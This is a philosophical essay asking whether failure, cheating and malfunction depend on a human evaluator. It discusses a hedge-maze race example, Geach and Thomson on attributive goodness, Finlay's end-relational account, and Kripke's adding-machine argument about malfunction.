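# Whether "failure" and "cheating" require a human evaluator

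## What it would mean for a word to need an evaluator

"Failure", "success" and "cheating" are evaluative terms. We use them to say how well or badly a person or thing did, whereas we use purely descriptive words only to say what something is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists "red" and "water" as purely descriptive. Many evaluative words also describe. Someone who calls an action bad says little else about it, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, someone who calls it selfish also says that the agent gave herself a certain priority over others. Philosophers call such concepts thick. "Cheating" resembles "selfish" in this way, since many bad acts are not cheating. "Failure" is closer to "bad", since bridges, harvests and exam candidates that fail have little in common except that each fell short of something.

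People use the words "failure" and "cheating" even when nobody is judging. Engineers say that a pump failed overnight in an empty building, biologists call certain microbes cheaters, and computer scientists say that a program cheated on a test. These descriptions may be literally true, or they may depend in some way on people, so that without people nothing would fail or cheat. The dispute is hard to settle in that form because "it needs an evaluator" can mean at least five things.

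A standard is whatever determines what counts as doing well or badly, whether that is a purpose, a rule, a function, a specification or a score. An evaluator is anyone or anything that applies a standard to a case, or whose purposes or attitudes supply the standard. An evaluator can apply a standard without supplying it, as a teacher does when she marks papers to an examination board's scheme.

### The hedge-maze race

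Suppose a village club holds a race in a hedge maze. The rules, posted at the entrance, are to reach the gate on the far side before sunset and to keep to the paths. Nobody attends the gate, but a light-beam sensor there logs "finished" and the time when anyone crosses the line. Two people read the rules, sign the entry sheet and set off. One, the lost runner, keeps taking wrong turns and never reaches the gate. The other, the climber, goes over the hedges to the gate and crosses the line. Nobody sees either of them.

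Most people would say that the lost runner failed and that the climber cheated. The gate applies an objective-defined criterion, which is a test of success given wholly by a stated goal, formula or scoring procedure, with no appeal to anyone's judgement. ("Objective" here means a goal, not "impartial".) By that criterion the climber succeeded exactly as an honest runner would have, because the gate cannot detect how anyone got there. The notice sets a more demanding standard, which covers the route as well as the arrival. That standard need not be any vaguer than the gate's, since a camera over every hedge could test for it.

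### Five claims

Somebody who holds that "failure" or "cheating" needs an evaluator may have any of these in mind:

1. The speaker claim: someone must use the word.
2. The verdict claim: a judge's verdict makes the word true of the case.
3. The source claim: someone's purposes or practices supply the standard.
4. The insider claim: only those who share certain concerns can apply the word.
5. The caring claim: someone must care about the standard for missing it to be bad.

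### Using a word and its being true

The speaker claim is correct but has no interesting consequences. Calling the lost runner a failure requires a language, but so does calling Everest a mountain, and Everest does not depend on English. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) distinguishes brute facts, which require no human institutions, from institutional facts, which do. That Everest has snow and ice near its summit is a brute fact. People need language to state it, but the fact is distinct from the statement.

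According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul Boghossian's book against relativism, *Fear of Knowledge*, distinguishes two theses. The first is that our needs and interests determine which descriptions we find useful, and the second is that the facts themselves depend on our descriptions. Boghossian argues that the first does not support the second, though it is easy to move from one to the other. To show how strange the second is, he cites Bruno Latour, who held that tuberculosis could not have killed anyone before Koch found the bacillus in 1882. A village that holds races will want a word for not finishing them. That interest explains why the village has the word, but it did not cause the lost runner to miss the gate.

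Boghossian accepts, however, that facts about money, priests and presidents depend on how people think and talk. So "failure" could need speakers in the trivial way that "mountain" does and also depend on people in the more serious way that "money" does.

### Verdicts

If the verdict claim is right, the lost runner has not failed yet, because nobody has judged her run and the recorder has no entry for her. A club member who noticed the gap in the log on Monday would be causing her failure, though he would surely say he had discovered it. The climber's case is worse for the claim, because the only verdict on record is a favourable one, "finished". If that verdict settled the matter, a steward who later found broken branches and a shoe in the hedge would have no cheating to discover. In some sports an umpire's call does settle the matter, but the maze has no umpire.

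The closest thing to a serious defence of the verdict claim comes from dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably rely on a computer system. In *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, Randell (2008) defines a system failure as an event in which the service is "adjudged to have deviated" from the system's function. He calls whatever does the adjudging a judgemental system, a broad term that covers a failure-detector circuit, a person holding a specification, and a court of enquiry that sits long afterwards. In his earlier slides, *Facing Up to Faults*, Randell (2004) defined failure without the word "adjudged", as a deviation from what the system is aimed at. He added that a system may fail in the sense that another system "makes, or could in principle have made" a judgement of failure.

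If failure requires an actual judgement, the lost runner does not fail until Monday, but if a possible judgement is enough, she failed at sunset, because a steward at the gate could have said so. But a drunken steward could also have said that an honest winner failed, and his judgement should not count. The obvious fix is to count only the judgements of a good judge in good conditions. *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value* (O'Neill, 1992) describes a philosophical account of colour built this way: a thing is green if and only if it would look green to an ideal observer in ideal conditions. Grass would therefore still be green if everyone were blind. O'Neill uses the case to separate two senses in which a property can be independent of evaluators. It is independent in the weak sense if it exists when no evaluator is present, and in the strong sense if one can say what it is without mentioning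 evaluators. On this account, greenness is independent only in the weak sense.

The lost runner suggests that failure is not like that. An ideal steward would go by the fact that she was not at the gate before sunset, and we can state both that fact and the test she missed without mentioning a steward. A good judge is good because he gets the standard right. Randell allows that a judgemental system may fail "as judged by some yet higher system", and that different judges may reach different judgements. If a judge can be mistaken, either there is something for him to be mistaken about, or his mistake is only the opinion of a higher judge, who can be mistaken in turn, and so on without end. None of this counts against Randell's practical advice. Specifications are often missing, incomplete or wrong, and then somebody has to decide what to treat as a failure. That is a good reason to appoint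 judges, but a weak reason to think that their verdicts are what make something a failure.

### Where the standard comes from

The source claim does much better, and it holds for both runners. Without the club, the notice and the entry sheet, a woman who wanders among hedges until dark has not failed at anything unless she had some plan of her own, and a man who climbs over a hedge has not cheated anyone.

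Something can depend on people in this way and still be a matter of fact. Searle observes that it is a fact only by human agreement that the New York Giants won the 1991 Super Bowl, yet it is not a matter of anyone's preferences, evaluations or moral attitudes. He explains this by separating two senses of "objective". The first applies to judgements. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is objective, but "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is not, because its truth depends on the attitudes of those who make and hear it. In the second sense, a thing is objective if it would exist without minds. A race would not exist without minds, but whether the lost runner reached the gate before sunset is still objective in the first sense.

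The people who supply a standard also need not be present when something meets or misses it. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, an article on Searle's account of technical functions, quotes his remark that an object is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one, or regard it as one. The making may have happened long ago. Similarly, the club's members could all leave the country on the morning of the race, and the standard they posted the night before would still apply.

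Arguments for the source claim are easily mistaken for arguments for the verdict claim. In *System Dependability*, the software engineer Sommerville (2011) maintains that failure "is a judgement rather than an absolute" and that nobody can decide objectively whether a system has failed. He gives three reasons. Specifications simplify reality too much to cover everything a complex system should do. Users neither read specifications nor care about them. And different people want different things from the same system, so one sees desirable behaviour where another sees a failure. These reasons show that the specification is not the whole standard, that users judge by something else, and that there are several standards in play. In Sommerville's example, one group of staff needs a second group to enter information that the second group has no use for. Whatever the software requires, it will serve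 one group badly, even if neither group has yet formed an opinion of it. The example therefore shows that the groups' purposes conflict, but not that their verdicts create failures.

Sommerville could reply that people sometimes do not know what they want from a system until they have used it, so the user's judgement may itself settle the standard. In those cases, the verdict claim and the source claim are nearly equivalent. But this is not true of every system, and Sommerville thinks engineers can write a definitive specification for control systems. The maze is similar, because the club settled what it wanted before anyone ran.

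### Sharing a concern and caring about the result

The insider claim fails for the lost runner but may hold for the one who went over the hedge. A visitor who has never heard of racing and sees no point in it can still apply "did not reach the gate before sunset" to the lost runner, given a watch and a view of the gate. The recorder needs even less. The visitor can also see a man go over a hedge, but to call this cheating he has to know that runners were supposed to go around it and that going over it gained an advantage the others had forgone. Perhaps he could learn all that as an anthropologist might, without caring about it himself, though he might then misjudge the next case, where someone squeezes through a gap. Either way, the insider claim is about who can apply the word. Even if it is true, the climber could have cheated while every insider was asleep.

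The caring claim is about whether a failure is bad. Suppose the lost runner gave up on the race within ten minutes and spent a pleasant afternoon on a bench, and the club has since forgotten the event. She still missed the standard, but it is hard to say what is bad about that. So it seems that someone has to care for a failure to be bad, though a runner can fail even if no one cares.

O'Neill offers a case that complicates the second half. Mild winters are good for greenfly and other conditions harm them, even if the gardener wants them dead and no human observer approves of their doing well. O'Neill explains flourishing by what is normal for the species, so a living thing that does not develop its kind's normal characteristics is stunted or defective whatever anyone feels about it. He is equally firm that nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. The gardener can know exactly what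 is good for greenfly and consistently believe that she should harm them. The caring claim therefore needs to distinguish between something being bad for a creature and there being a reason to mind it. If O'Neill is right, something can be bad for greenfly without anyone caring, but his argument leaves open whether there can be a reason to mind it without someone who cares.

If the climber alone does not care about keeping to the paths, he has still cheated. But if nobody in the village has cared for years, and everyone goes over the hedges every summer in full view, the rule on the notice may no longer be in force. If it isn't, he has not cheated. The lost runner, by contrast, has still failed even if nobody cares about her result, though her failure may then not be bad.

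### Human evaluators and other evaluators

A word could need an evaluator without needing a human one. The gate applies a standard without a human present, as does Randell's failure-detector circuit, so applying a standard doesn't require a human. It is less clear whether supplying one does. The gate's criterion came from the club, and somebody might argue that every machine's standard ultimately comes from a person. But people may not be the only creatures with purposes. A dog that jumps for a ball and misses has fallen short of something it wanted, whether or not any human wanted it too. If that is a failure, the dog is its evaluator in the source sense.

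The absence of a human observer does not show that nobody failed in the maze. Even if failure does not require a human, it might still require an evaluator, such as the dog. O'Neill assumes for his discussion that only human persons are evaluating agents. This assumption does no harm there, because his account of how greenfly flourish mentions no creature's attitudes. An argument that replaced human attitudes with animal ones would show much less, because it would still rely on an evaluator.

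### Why failure and cheating may come apart

Failure seems to need only a standard and something that falls short of it, while cheating seems to need a rule that binds the agent who breaks it. Suppose that before the race the club's groundsman rolls a ball down the last path to see whether the slope will carry it to the gate, and the ball stops halfway. It has failed the test, though no rule binds a ball. Now suppose that a postman who has not entered the race climbs the same hedges as the climber that afternoon to shorten his round, and crosses the same line. The recorder logs "finished" for him too. He may have trespassed, and he has damaged a hedge, but he has not cheated, because the race's rules do not bind him.

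## Failure as falling short of a standard

The groundsman's ball stopped halfway down the path, and it had failed his test before he walked down to look. A short argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. To fail is to fall short of a standard.
2. Once there is a standard, the facts settle whether something meets it.
3. So a thing can fail even if nobody ever judges it.

If the argument works, the verdict claim is false of failure. The argument doesn't affect the source claim, because its second premise starts from an existing standard and doesn't specify where that standard came from. The philosophers who have done most to support the argument wrote mainly about "good" and "bad", but their work applies fairly easily to failure, since a bad watch is one that falls short as a watch.

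### Good as what?

The philosopher Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) distinguishes predicative adjectives from attributive ones. "Red" is predicative. A red car is a car and is red, and two people could establish these facts separately if one saw from a distance that the thing was red and a keen-sighted but colour-blind friend saw that it was a car. "Big" is attributive. A big flea is not a big animal, so "big" makes sense only together with "flea". Geach classed "good" and "bad" as attributive too, because nobody could work out that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car.

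"Failed" seems to work the same way. The lost runner failed as an entrant in the race but did rather well as someone looking for a quiet afternoon, and there is no further question of whether she failed without reference to some standard.

Geach's opponents, whom he called the Oxford Moralists, held that the main use of "good" is to commend. A newspaper reporter who writes "Hutton was batting on a good wicket" is not recommending anything, so they said that the reporter means the sort of wicket cricket fans would call good. Geach replied that someone who understood cricket but cared nothing for it could say what a good batting wicket is, whatever the fans' tastes. He added that a man can have a good stomach even though there is no group of stomach enthusiasts to call it good.

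The Oxford Moralists also argued that a good knife and a good stomach have different features, so only the commendation stays the same across uses of "good". Geach answered that we cannot square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet "the square of" is not ambiguous, and each number has exactly one square. Similarly, once we know what a hygrometer is for, we can work out what a good one would be like. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we report our tastes when we evaluate things. But it does not refute the source claim, because there would be no batting wickets if people did not play cricket, and Geach's indifferent outsider has to learn how they play it.

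Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the idea in *Normativity* (2008). She calls a kind "goodness-fixing" if what it is to be a thing of that kind sets the standard for a good one. Turp (2016), in *Goodness*, contrasts spades with mud. Spades are for digging, so a good spade has the properties that suit it to digging. Mud can be good for farmers, brick-makers and bathing hippopotamuses, but it isn't good or bad simply as mud. Turp also quotes Joseph Raz's list of other kinds that have no good members, including stones, streams, stars and electrons.

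Turp describes evaluation as identifying the kind a thing belongs to and then measuring it against the standard for that kind. One critic objected that we could not then evaluate the only specimen of a kind, because we would have nothing to compare it with. Turp answers that we compare it with the standard, not with other specimens. The same is true of failure, so the lost runner would have failed even if nobody else had entered.

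### MacIntyre's watch

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that an evaluation can follow from facts alone. His example is the inference from "This watch is inaccurate" to "This is a bad watch", which he considers valid even though the premise is factual and the conclusion is evaluative. His reason is that nobody can define a watch without relying on the idea of a good watch.

Vallicella disagrees in *After MacIntyre*. The dictionary defines a watch as a portable timepiece designed for the wrist or the pocket, which covers good and bad watches alike. If accuracy were part of the definition, a watch that ran slow would not be a watch, and no watch could need repair. Vallicella suspects that MacIntyre reaches an evaluative conclusion only because he had already included the evaluation in his concept of a watch.

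*Factual and Evaluative* (2021), a reply to Vallicella, defends a weaker reading of MacIntyre. On this reading, the definition of a watch includes a standard but does not imply that every watch meets it. Someone who straps a live mouse to his wrist and calls it a watch, with no idea how to assess its timekeeping, has not understood what a timepiece is. A person who says we can evaluate watches by how well they keep time is stating a fact about watches, because she has not yet evaluated any.

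That answers the point about repairs. It may not satisfy Vallicella on the larger question, because he could say that a definition that includes a standard is no longer purely factual. But the argument about failure depends only on the claim that a slow watch falls short of a standard for watches, which both sides accept. Whether anyone has a reason to mind that the watch is slow is a separate question.

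Watches that have stopped altogether are a harder case. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in his lecture *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, holds that a thing belongs to a kind such as "hammer" only if it can serve the purpose that goes with the kind, and that something outside the kind is neither a good one nor a poor one. Taken strictly, this means that a watch with a snapped mainspring is not a watch, and therefore not a poor watch, so the most complete failures would not be failures. Turp has a similar difficulty with a spade that rusts until it is no longer a spade. The word "designed" in the dictionary definition offers a solution, since a watchmaker made the stopped watch to tell the time. But then the watch has its standard because of its history, which includes a person with a purpose.

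### Interests and apple grades

Other philosophers begin with people's interests. Paul Ziff, in *Semantic Analysis* (1960), concluded that "good" means "answering to certain interests". JSH's online tribute, *Paul Ziff (1920-2003)*, gives examples. A good knife is normally sharp and free of rust, and a good apple normally tastes good, because that is what we want from them. But for a painter arranging a still life, a good apple is one that looks right, however it tastes. We judge from the context whose interests are in question.

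If Ziff is right, a delicious apple with a large bruise fails the painter but may suit the cook, and no apple can fail if nobody has any interest in apples. This is the source claim applied to every use of the word, but it is not the verdict claim, since the apple fails to answer to the painter's interests even when she can't see the bruise.

Turp objects that we can recognise excellent workmanship in obsolete or alien technology, and that a person with no interest in planting potatoes can correctly believe that a spade is a good one. These examples count against the view that the speaker's own interests set the standard. They are less effective against Ziff, because the aliens who built the technology presumably had interests too. Turp also grants that a spade's purpose depends on human agency, and that a spade too heavy to lift is a bad one.

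J. O. Urmson's "On Grading" (1950) addresses the related question of where the criteria come from. His main example was grading apples as "super", "extra fancy", "fancy" or "domestic". Grading an apple means seeing how far it meets the criteria for these labels. Whyte and Thompson (2010), in *A Role for Ethical Analysis in Social Research*, read Urmson as drawing attention to social practice. On their reading, a grading label is not merely another name for its criteria, and people could have settled on different criteria.

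American apple grades are an example of a standard that people create. According to USDA's *Apple Standards*, the US Department of Agriculture issues grade standards after a public rulemaking, partly to give buyers and sellers a convenient basis for trade. The colour rules in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, specify a percentage of colour for each variety listed in a table and exempt all others. So one of two equally pale apples can miss a grade for lack of colour while the other does not, because officials listed only the first apple's variety. Even so, a pale apple of a listed variety misses the grade while it is still in a sealed crate and nobody has inspected it.

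For solid red varieties, the regulation counts only the area with "a good shade of solid red", so the standard contains the word "good". For borderline apples, there may be no fact about whether they meet the standard until an inspector decides. Von Wright, in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, attributes this sort of vagueness to the descriptive words on which an evaluation rests. If a good carving knife is one that cuts smoothly, "good" is exactly as vague as "smooth". The second premise of the argument therefore holds only for clear cases, such as an entirely green apple of a solid red variety, but these are enough for the conclusion.

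### Ends without anyone who wants them

Von Wright also explains how a judgement can depend on what somebody wants and still be true or false. A man carving meat wants smooth slices, and he calls the sharper of two knives the better one. Given what he wants, it follows logically that the knife that cuts more smoothly is better. But he is also assuming that the sharper knife cuts more smoothly, which is a causal claim and may be wrong. If he prefers a knife only because it belonged to his grandfather, there is nothing for him to be wrong about, and von Wright says he is not judging how good the knife is as an instrument.

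Stephen Finlay's end-relational account goes further and does without the man. Finlay set it out in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), whose second chapter *On Goodness* (2020) describes as exceptional in being a recent semantic analysis of "good" by a philosopher. Roughly, to call something good is to say that it is good for some end, where an end is just a possible state of affairs. An event *p* is good relative to an end *e* if it makes *e* more likely than it would otherwise be:

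Pr(*e* | *p*) > Pr(*e* | not-*p*)

In O'Neill's greenfly example, a hard frost is good relative to the end that the greenfly die, and bad relative to the end that they multiply. A gardener and an admirer of greenfly want opposite things, but they can agree on both statements, and both would be true even if neither person existed. So the evaluation is relative to an end, not to a person. Speakers usually leave the end unstated, so when the gardener says "That was a good frost", her listeners work out which end she means, usually from what she seems to want. For Finlay, her desire helps explain what she is talking about, but it is not part of what makes the statement true.

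Failure needs a slightly different treatment, because something can be good relative to an end that nobody reaches. A compass would have made the lost runner more likely to reach the gate, but she might have carried one and still failed. The natural extension of Finlay's account is that a thing fails relative to an end if it does not bring that end about. Failure would then require an end, but nobody would need to have that end, and it could be any possible state of affairs.

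### The stone and the wall

If missing any condition counted as failing, failure would be far too common, because everything that happened would be a failure in endlessly many ways and a success in endlessly many others. Suppose a stone works loose from a hillside and lands three metres from a wall. For any distance *d*, there is the condition of landing within *d* metres of the wall. The stone meets this condition if *d* is three or more and misses it otherwise, so it meets infinitely many conditions about distance alone and misses infinitely many others. There are also conditions unrelated to distance, such as landing on its flattest side or landing on a Tuesday.

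A defender of the argument could accept without difficulty that the stone fails in infinitely many ways, just as Everest is lower than infinitely many possible heights. But being lower than ten thousand metres is not a shortcoming in Everest. If the stone's failures are all of this kind, "failed" means only "did not", as it can in "The stone failed to reach the wall". That use of the word needs no evaluator, but the dispute is about failure as a shortcoming.

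So the first premise must mean that to fail is to fall short of a standard that applies to the thing, not just any condition we could state. Geach made a similar point about events. He thought the word "event" is too empty to convey a standard, so it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. But it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god.

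An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps to explain what "applies" involves. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in what he wrote, so he should correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine". The shopper cannot correct his mistake that way, because it is in what he bought. The mistakes differ, even though the words and the groceries are the same, because the shopper was using his list to decide what to buy and the detective was using his to record it.

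The same is true of the stone. "It will land within a metre of the wall" turned out to be false. If a surveyor wrote this as a prediction, the surveyor was wrong and nothing is the matter with the stone. If an engineer wrote it as the requirement for a chute that delivers stones to builders, and this stone came down the chute, the chute has failed. If the groundsman had only been betting on how far his ball would roll, he would have lost the bet, but the ball would not have failed at anything. So a condition is a standard for something only if a mismatch counts against that thing rather than against the person who stated the condition.

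### What makes a standard apply

Thomson would answer that a thing's kind determines which standard applies to it, which gives the right result for the stone. Stones are not a goodness-fixing kind, so this one has not failed, however many conditions it doesn't meet. A watch that loses an hour a day falls short of the standard for watches, and the mismatch counts against the watch because its owner would adjust the watch, not her idea of the time.

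But there may be as many kinds as there are conditions. Von Wright discusses a knife that carves mutton well and pork badly. He suggests that we can call it a good mutton knife and a poor pork knife, treating these as two kinds with different purposes. But then we could also call any stone that can hit a wall a "wall-striker", and ours would be a poor one. Turp argues that designers cannot give an object whatever function they like, because a thing wholly unsuited to digging is not a spade. This rules out a spade made of tofu but not wall-strikers, since the stone could have hit the wall. The obvious difference between watches and wall-strikers is that people make and use watches to tell the time, while nobody has made or used this stone to hit anything. For artefacts, then, a kind determines a standard only in combination with somebody's purposes. That brings back an evaluator in the source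 sense, although the evaluator may have died centuries ago and, if Turp's alien technology is possible, need not have been human.

If someone had thrown the stone at the wall, the standard would be much easier to identify. Her aim picks out hitting the wall from everything else the stone might have done, and it makes the mismatch count against the throw. She would try to throw harder next time, and if she said instead that she had been aiming three metres short, we would suspect her of saving face. She has missed even if she walks away without looking. There is still an evaluator, because her purpose supplies the standard, but she is also the one who fails, like the dog that misses its ball. Perhaps an artificial agent could also be both the evaluator and the one who fails, if it has aims of its own.

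Aims do not account for everything we call failure, however. Watches and pumps can fail, though they have no aims. The lost runner gave up her aim and still failed, because she had entered the race under the club's rules. In these cases the standard comes from someone other than the thing or person that falls short.

The remaining option is the speaker's context, on which Ziff and Finlay both rely. Geach gives context a smaller role. He says that "Seggie is good" normally means that Seggie is a good man, but in the right conversation it might mean that he is a good deerstalker. Suppose two walkers see the stone come to rest. If they were hoping it would knock down a wall blocking their path, one of them might say that it had failed. If they were worried about the wall, neither would say so. Context explains how we understand each other when there are so many conditions to choose from. It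 brings back an evaluator, but at first only as a speaker who selects what the sentence is about, since the stone is three metres from the wall whatever either walker says.

But context does not help with a stone that nobody is talking about, because without a conversation no condition is more relevant than any other. Context also does not determine where the mistake lies. If the walkers are discussing the surveyor's prediction, the relevant condition is "within a metre", but the surveyor made the mistake, not the stone. To say that the stone itself failed, and not merely that it did not do something, the walkers have to rely on the hope that it would knock down the wall, and then the standard comes from somebody's attitude.

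It is easy to find a failure that nobody judged, but a failure that didn't depend on an evaluator at all would need a standard that didn't come from anyone's purposes. The parts of living things are the most promising candidates for having such a standard. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but Turp says that they are for pumping blood, because only the pumping contributed to our ancestors' fitness. On this account, nobody had to design hearts or want anything from them for pumping to be their function.

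## Malfunction in machines and in living things

A part or device malfunctions when it fails to do what it is for. If hearts are for pumping blood, a heart that stops has malfunctioned, although it had no aim and broke no rule. Whether malfunction needs an evaluator therefore depends on what gives a thing its function. People build machines for reasons, and Saul Kripke argued that without its builders' intentions, nothing would determine when a machine has malfunctioned.

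### Kripke's adding machine

The argument comes from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke's book about what makes it true that a person means one thing rather than another by a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out its main example. A sceptic invents a function called quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Adding 68 and 57 gives 125, but quadding them gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition by "plus".

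Kripke raised a similar question about machines. Suppose a box with number keys has printed the correct sum for every pair of small numbers that anyone has entered. Someone enters 68 and 57, and the box prints "5". If it is an adding machine, it has malfunctioned. If it is a quadding machine, it has worked perfectly, and "125" would have been the malfunction. The argument has six steps:

1. A machine malfunctions only if it does not do what it is supposed to do.
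2. What it is supposed to do depends on which program it is running.
3. Its physical make-up and behaviour fit more than one program.
4. So its physical make-up and behaviour do not settle which outputs are malfunctions.
5. The designer's intentions settle which program it is running.
6. So whether it malfunctions depends on the designer's intentions.

One objection to step 3 is that a mechanic could open the box and find a jammed gear. But Kripke pointed out that a designer might make use of gears that slip or wires that melt. Someone who wanted a quadding machine could have deliberately fitted a gear that jams at 57, in which case the jam is part of the mechanism. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that any claim about which program a machine is running idealises the machine, since no real machine matches its program perfectly.

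Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, works from the transcript of a 1984 lecture by Kripke and takes the most important point to be about the grammar of "malfunctioning". Kripke thought that the word relates an object to a program, although it looks like "hot", which names a property of a single object. A box may be malfunctioning when considered as an adding machine but not when considered as a quadding machine. Each of those claims may well describe a physical fact. But "the box is malfunctioning" is incomplete until something selects the program, much as Geach thought that "good" is incomplete until we know what kind of thing is meant. Burgess says we rarely notice this because ordinary machines come from people with definite intentions, whereas a box that fell from the sky would not.

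The conclusion agrees with what most people would say about simpler devices. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) describes a stapler that is full of staples but will not staple. Something is wrong with the stapler because it doesn't fasten sheets of paper, which somebody designed it to do.

Kripke's argument supports the source claim but not the verdict claim. If the designer built an adding machine, a wrong "5" printed in an empty office at night is a malfunction, even if she has died or would have mistaken it for a correct answer. It is less clear why her intentions should count for more than those of the machine's users. *Screwdriver Philosophy* raises this question about a coin used to turn a screw. The coin has the right shape, and its user has given it the job, but it is still not a screwdriver. The article finds nothing in Searle's theory that explains why designers should have this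 privilege. Whether designers or users have it matters little here, because both are people.

### What the machine would do if nothing went wrong

An obvious reply is that stuck gears are interference, and that we should ask what the box would do without that interference. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, the box might count as an adding machine because it would print the sum of any two numbers if its parts never failed.

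Kripke answers that it is circular to appeal to what the box would do "if its parts never failed". The phrase means "if it did not malfunction", and we cannot tell what counts as a malfunction until we know which program the box is running. For someone who wanted a quadding machine, the ideal conditions are the ones in which the gear always jams.

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* rejects the charge of circularity and defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function. We might avoid the circle by listing the normal conditions in physical terms, such as a temperature range and a supply voltage, without mentioning malfunction. We could then say what the box does within those limits. But the person who wanted the gear to jam could write a different list, and nothing about the box itself makes one list more correct than the other.

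Another difficulty is that addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, and any real adder, human or mechanical, will wear out before it reaches most of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in the same way. A glass on Earth would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same sort of object at Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add such enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not mean she has the potential to become world champion now. Boghossian seems to be right about the largest numbers, but they matter less in deciding whether "5" was a breakdown, since 68 and 57 are well within the box's range.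 The circularity is the more serious problem here because it affects small numbers too.

Burgess considers another reply from followers of the philosopher David Lewis, who hold that nature has its own divisions, like the planes along which a crystal splits. If addition is a more natural function than quaddition, perhaps the box is an adding machine because addition is the most natural function close to what it does, whatever anyone intended. Burgess says he can only stare at this incredulously. The reply also gives the wrong result for some machines. If a philosophy teacher built a quadding machine to show her students, it would not be malfunctioning when it printed "5", however unnatural quaddition is.

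None of these replies shows that we could identify a malfunction by examining the box alone. But steps 1 to 4 show only that a machine's present make-up and behaviour are not enough to determine whether it is malfunctioning. Step 5 gives one thing that could supply what is missing, and the argument does not rule out others, such as a history in which nobody intended anything.

### Turing's two kinds of error

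In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered the objection that machines never make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine prints something false. Abstract machines, which exist only in mathematics, cannot make errors of functioning, so Turing accepted that in this sense machines never make mistakes. But a machine with no fault could still print "0 = 1" repeatedly, and each line would be an error of conclusion.

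Either error can occur without the other. When the teacher's machine prints "5" for 68 and 57, it makes no error of functioning. But if a shopkeeper borrows it and reads the tape as ordinary arithmetic, the answer is wrong, which is an error of conclusion. Conversely, an adding machine with two faults that cancel out may print the correct sum, "125", even though it is malfunctioning.

Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion both depend on people. Designers set the standard for functioning, and Turing said that errors of conclusion can arise only when the printed marks have a meaning, which somebody has to give them. But neither kind of error requires anyone to judge that it has occurred. Once the marks have their ordinary meanings, "68 + 57 = 5" is false whatever the shopkeeper believes.

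Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue in *On malfunctioning software* (2014) that whether programs can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe them. The box shows why this might be so. One box can differ from its blueprint because a gear has worn down. But a program considered as a list of instructions does not wear down, and a computer that follows the list exactly has done what the list requires. If the result is still wrong, the instructions must fall short of something, most obviously what the programmers wanted.

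### Agreement among speakers

The argument so far has relied entirely on the designer's intentions, but Kripke's sceptic can question those too. Suppose she wrote "This machine adds" on the lid. She too has only ever added a finite number of pairs, so the sceptic can ask what makes it true that she meant addition by "adds". If nothing does, step 5 does not hold, because she had no definite intention for the machine to fall short of.

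Kripke set out a response on Wittgenstein's behalf, without endorsing it. It replaces the search for a fact about the individual with an account of when we are entitled to say that someone means addition. We may say this if his answers agree with his community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his mistakes are not bizarre. A grocer who gives the wrong total because he forgot to carry is still adding, but one who answers "5" to 68 plus 57 probably isn't. Such agreement is useful because we can use it to decide which grocers to buy from. On this view, we cannot call someone right or wrong if we consider him in isolation. Kripke suggested that if we say a man stranded alone on an island is following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him.

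Kripke warned against taking this to mean that the right answer is whatever the community says it is, because that would repeat the appeal to dispositions with a group in place of a person. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes someone who never carries when she adds, and so reliably answers "28" to 19 plus 19. If her dispositions determined what she meant, "28" would be correct. The same would be true for a whole village that never carried, if the village's dispositions determined what it meant.

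On Kripke's actual proposal, agreement entitles people to treat Jones as someone who adds, but it does not make 125 the sum of 68 and 57. This avoids the absurd result, but the practice of judging Jones is also governed by a rule, and the sceptic can ask what makes it true that the community is following this rule and not a variant that diverges from it next year. A thousand people with finite pasts seem no better placed to answer than one. Kripke called it "insane and intolerable" to conclude that nobody means anything. Any argument about malfunction also depends on its words having meaning, so it seems reasonable to assume that designers can have definite intentions, even without an agreed account of how. The community view also does not require a human community, since any creatures that compared and corrected one another's answers would do.

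### Searle's thumping heart

Kripke wanted to undermine the theory that the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer. If designers' intentions determine which program a machine is running, and the brain has no designer whose intentions we know, then nothing determines which program the brain is supposed to run.

Burgess extends the point to hearts. He notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a function as an activity or a purpose, which are different things. The Jarvik artificial heart has the purpose of pumping blood because its inventor designed it to do so. A natural heart also pumps blood, but if it is the product of natural selection, Burgess thinks that pumping is only its activity, not its purpose. His view implies that if both kinds of heart stopped, only the artificial one would have failed to fulfil its purpose, whereas doctors would say that both had failed.

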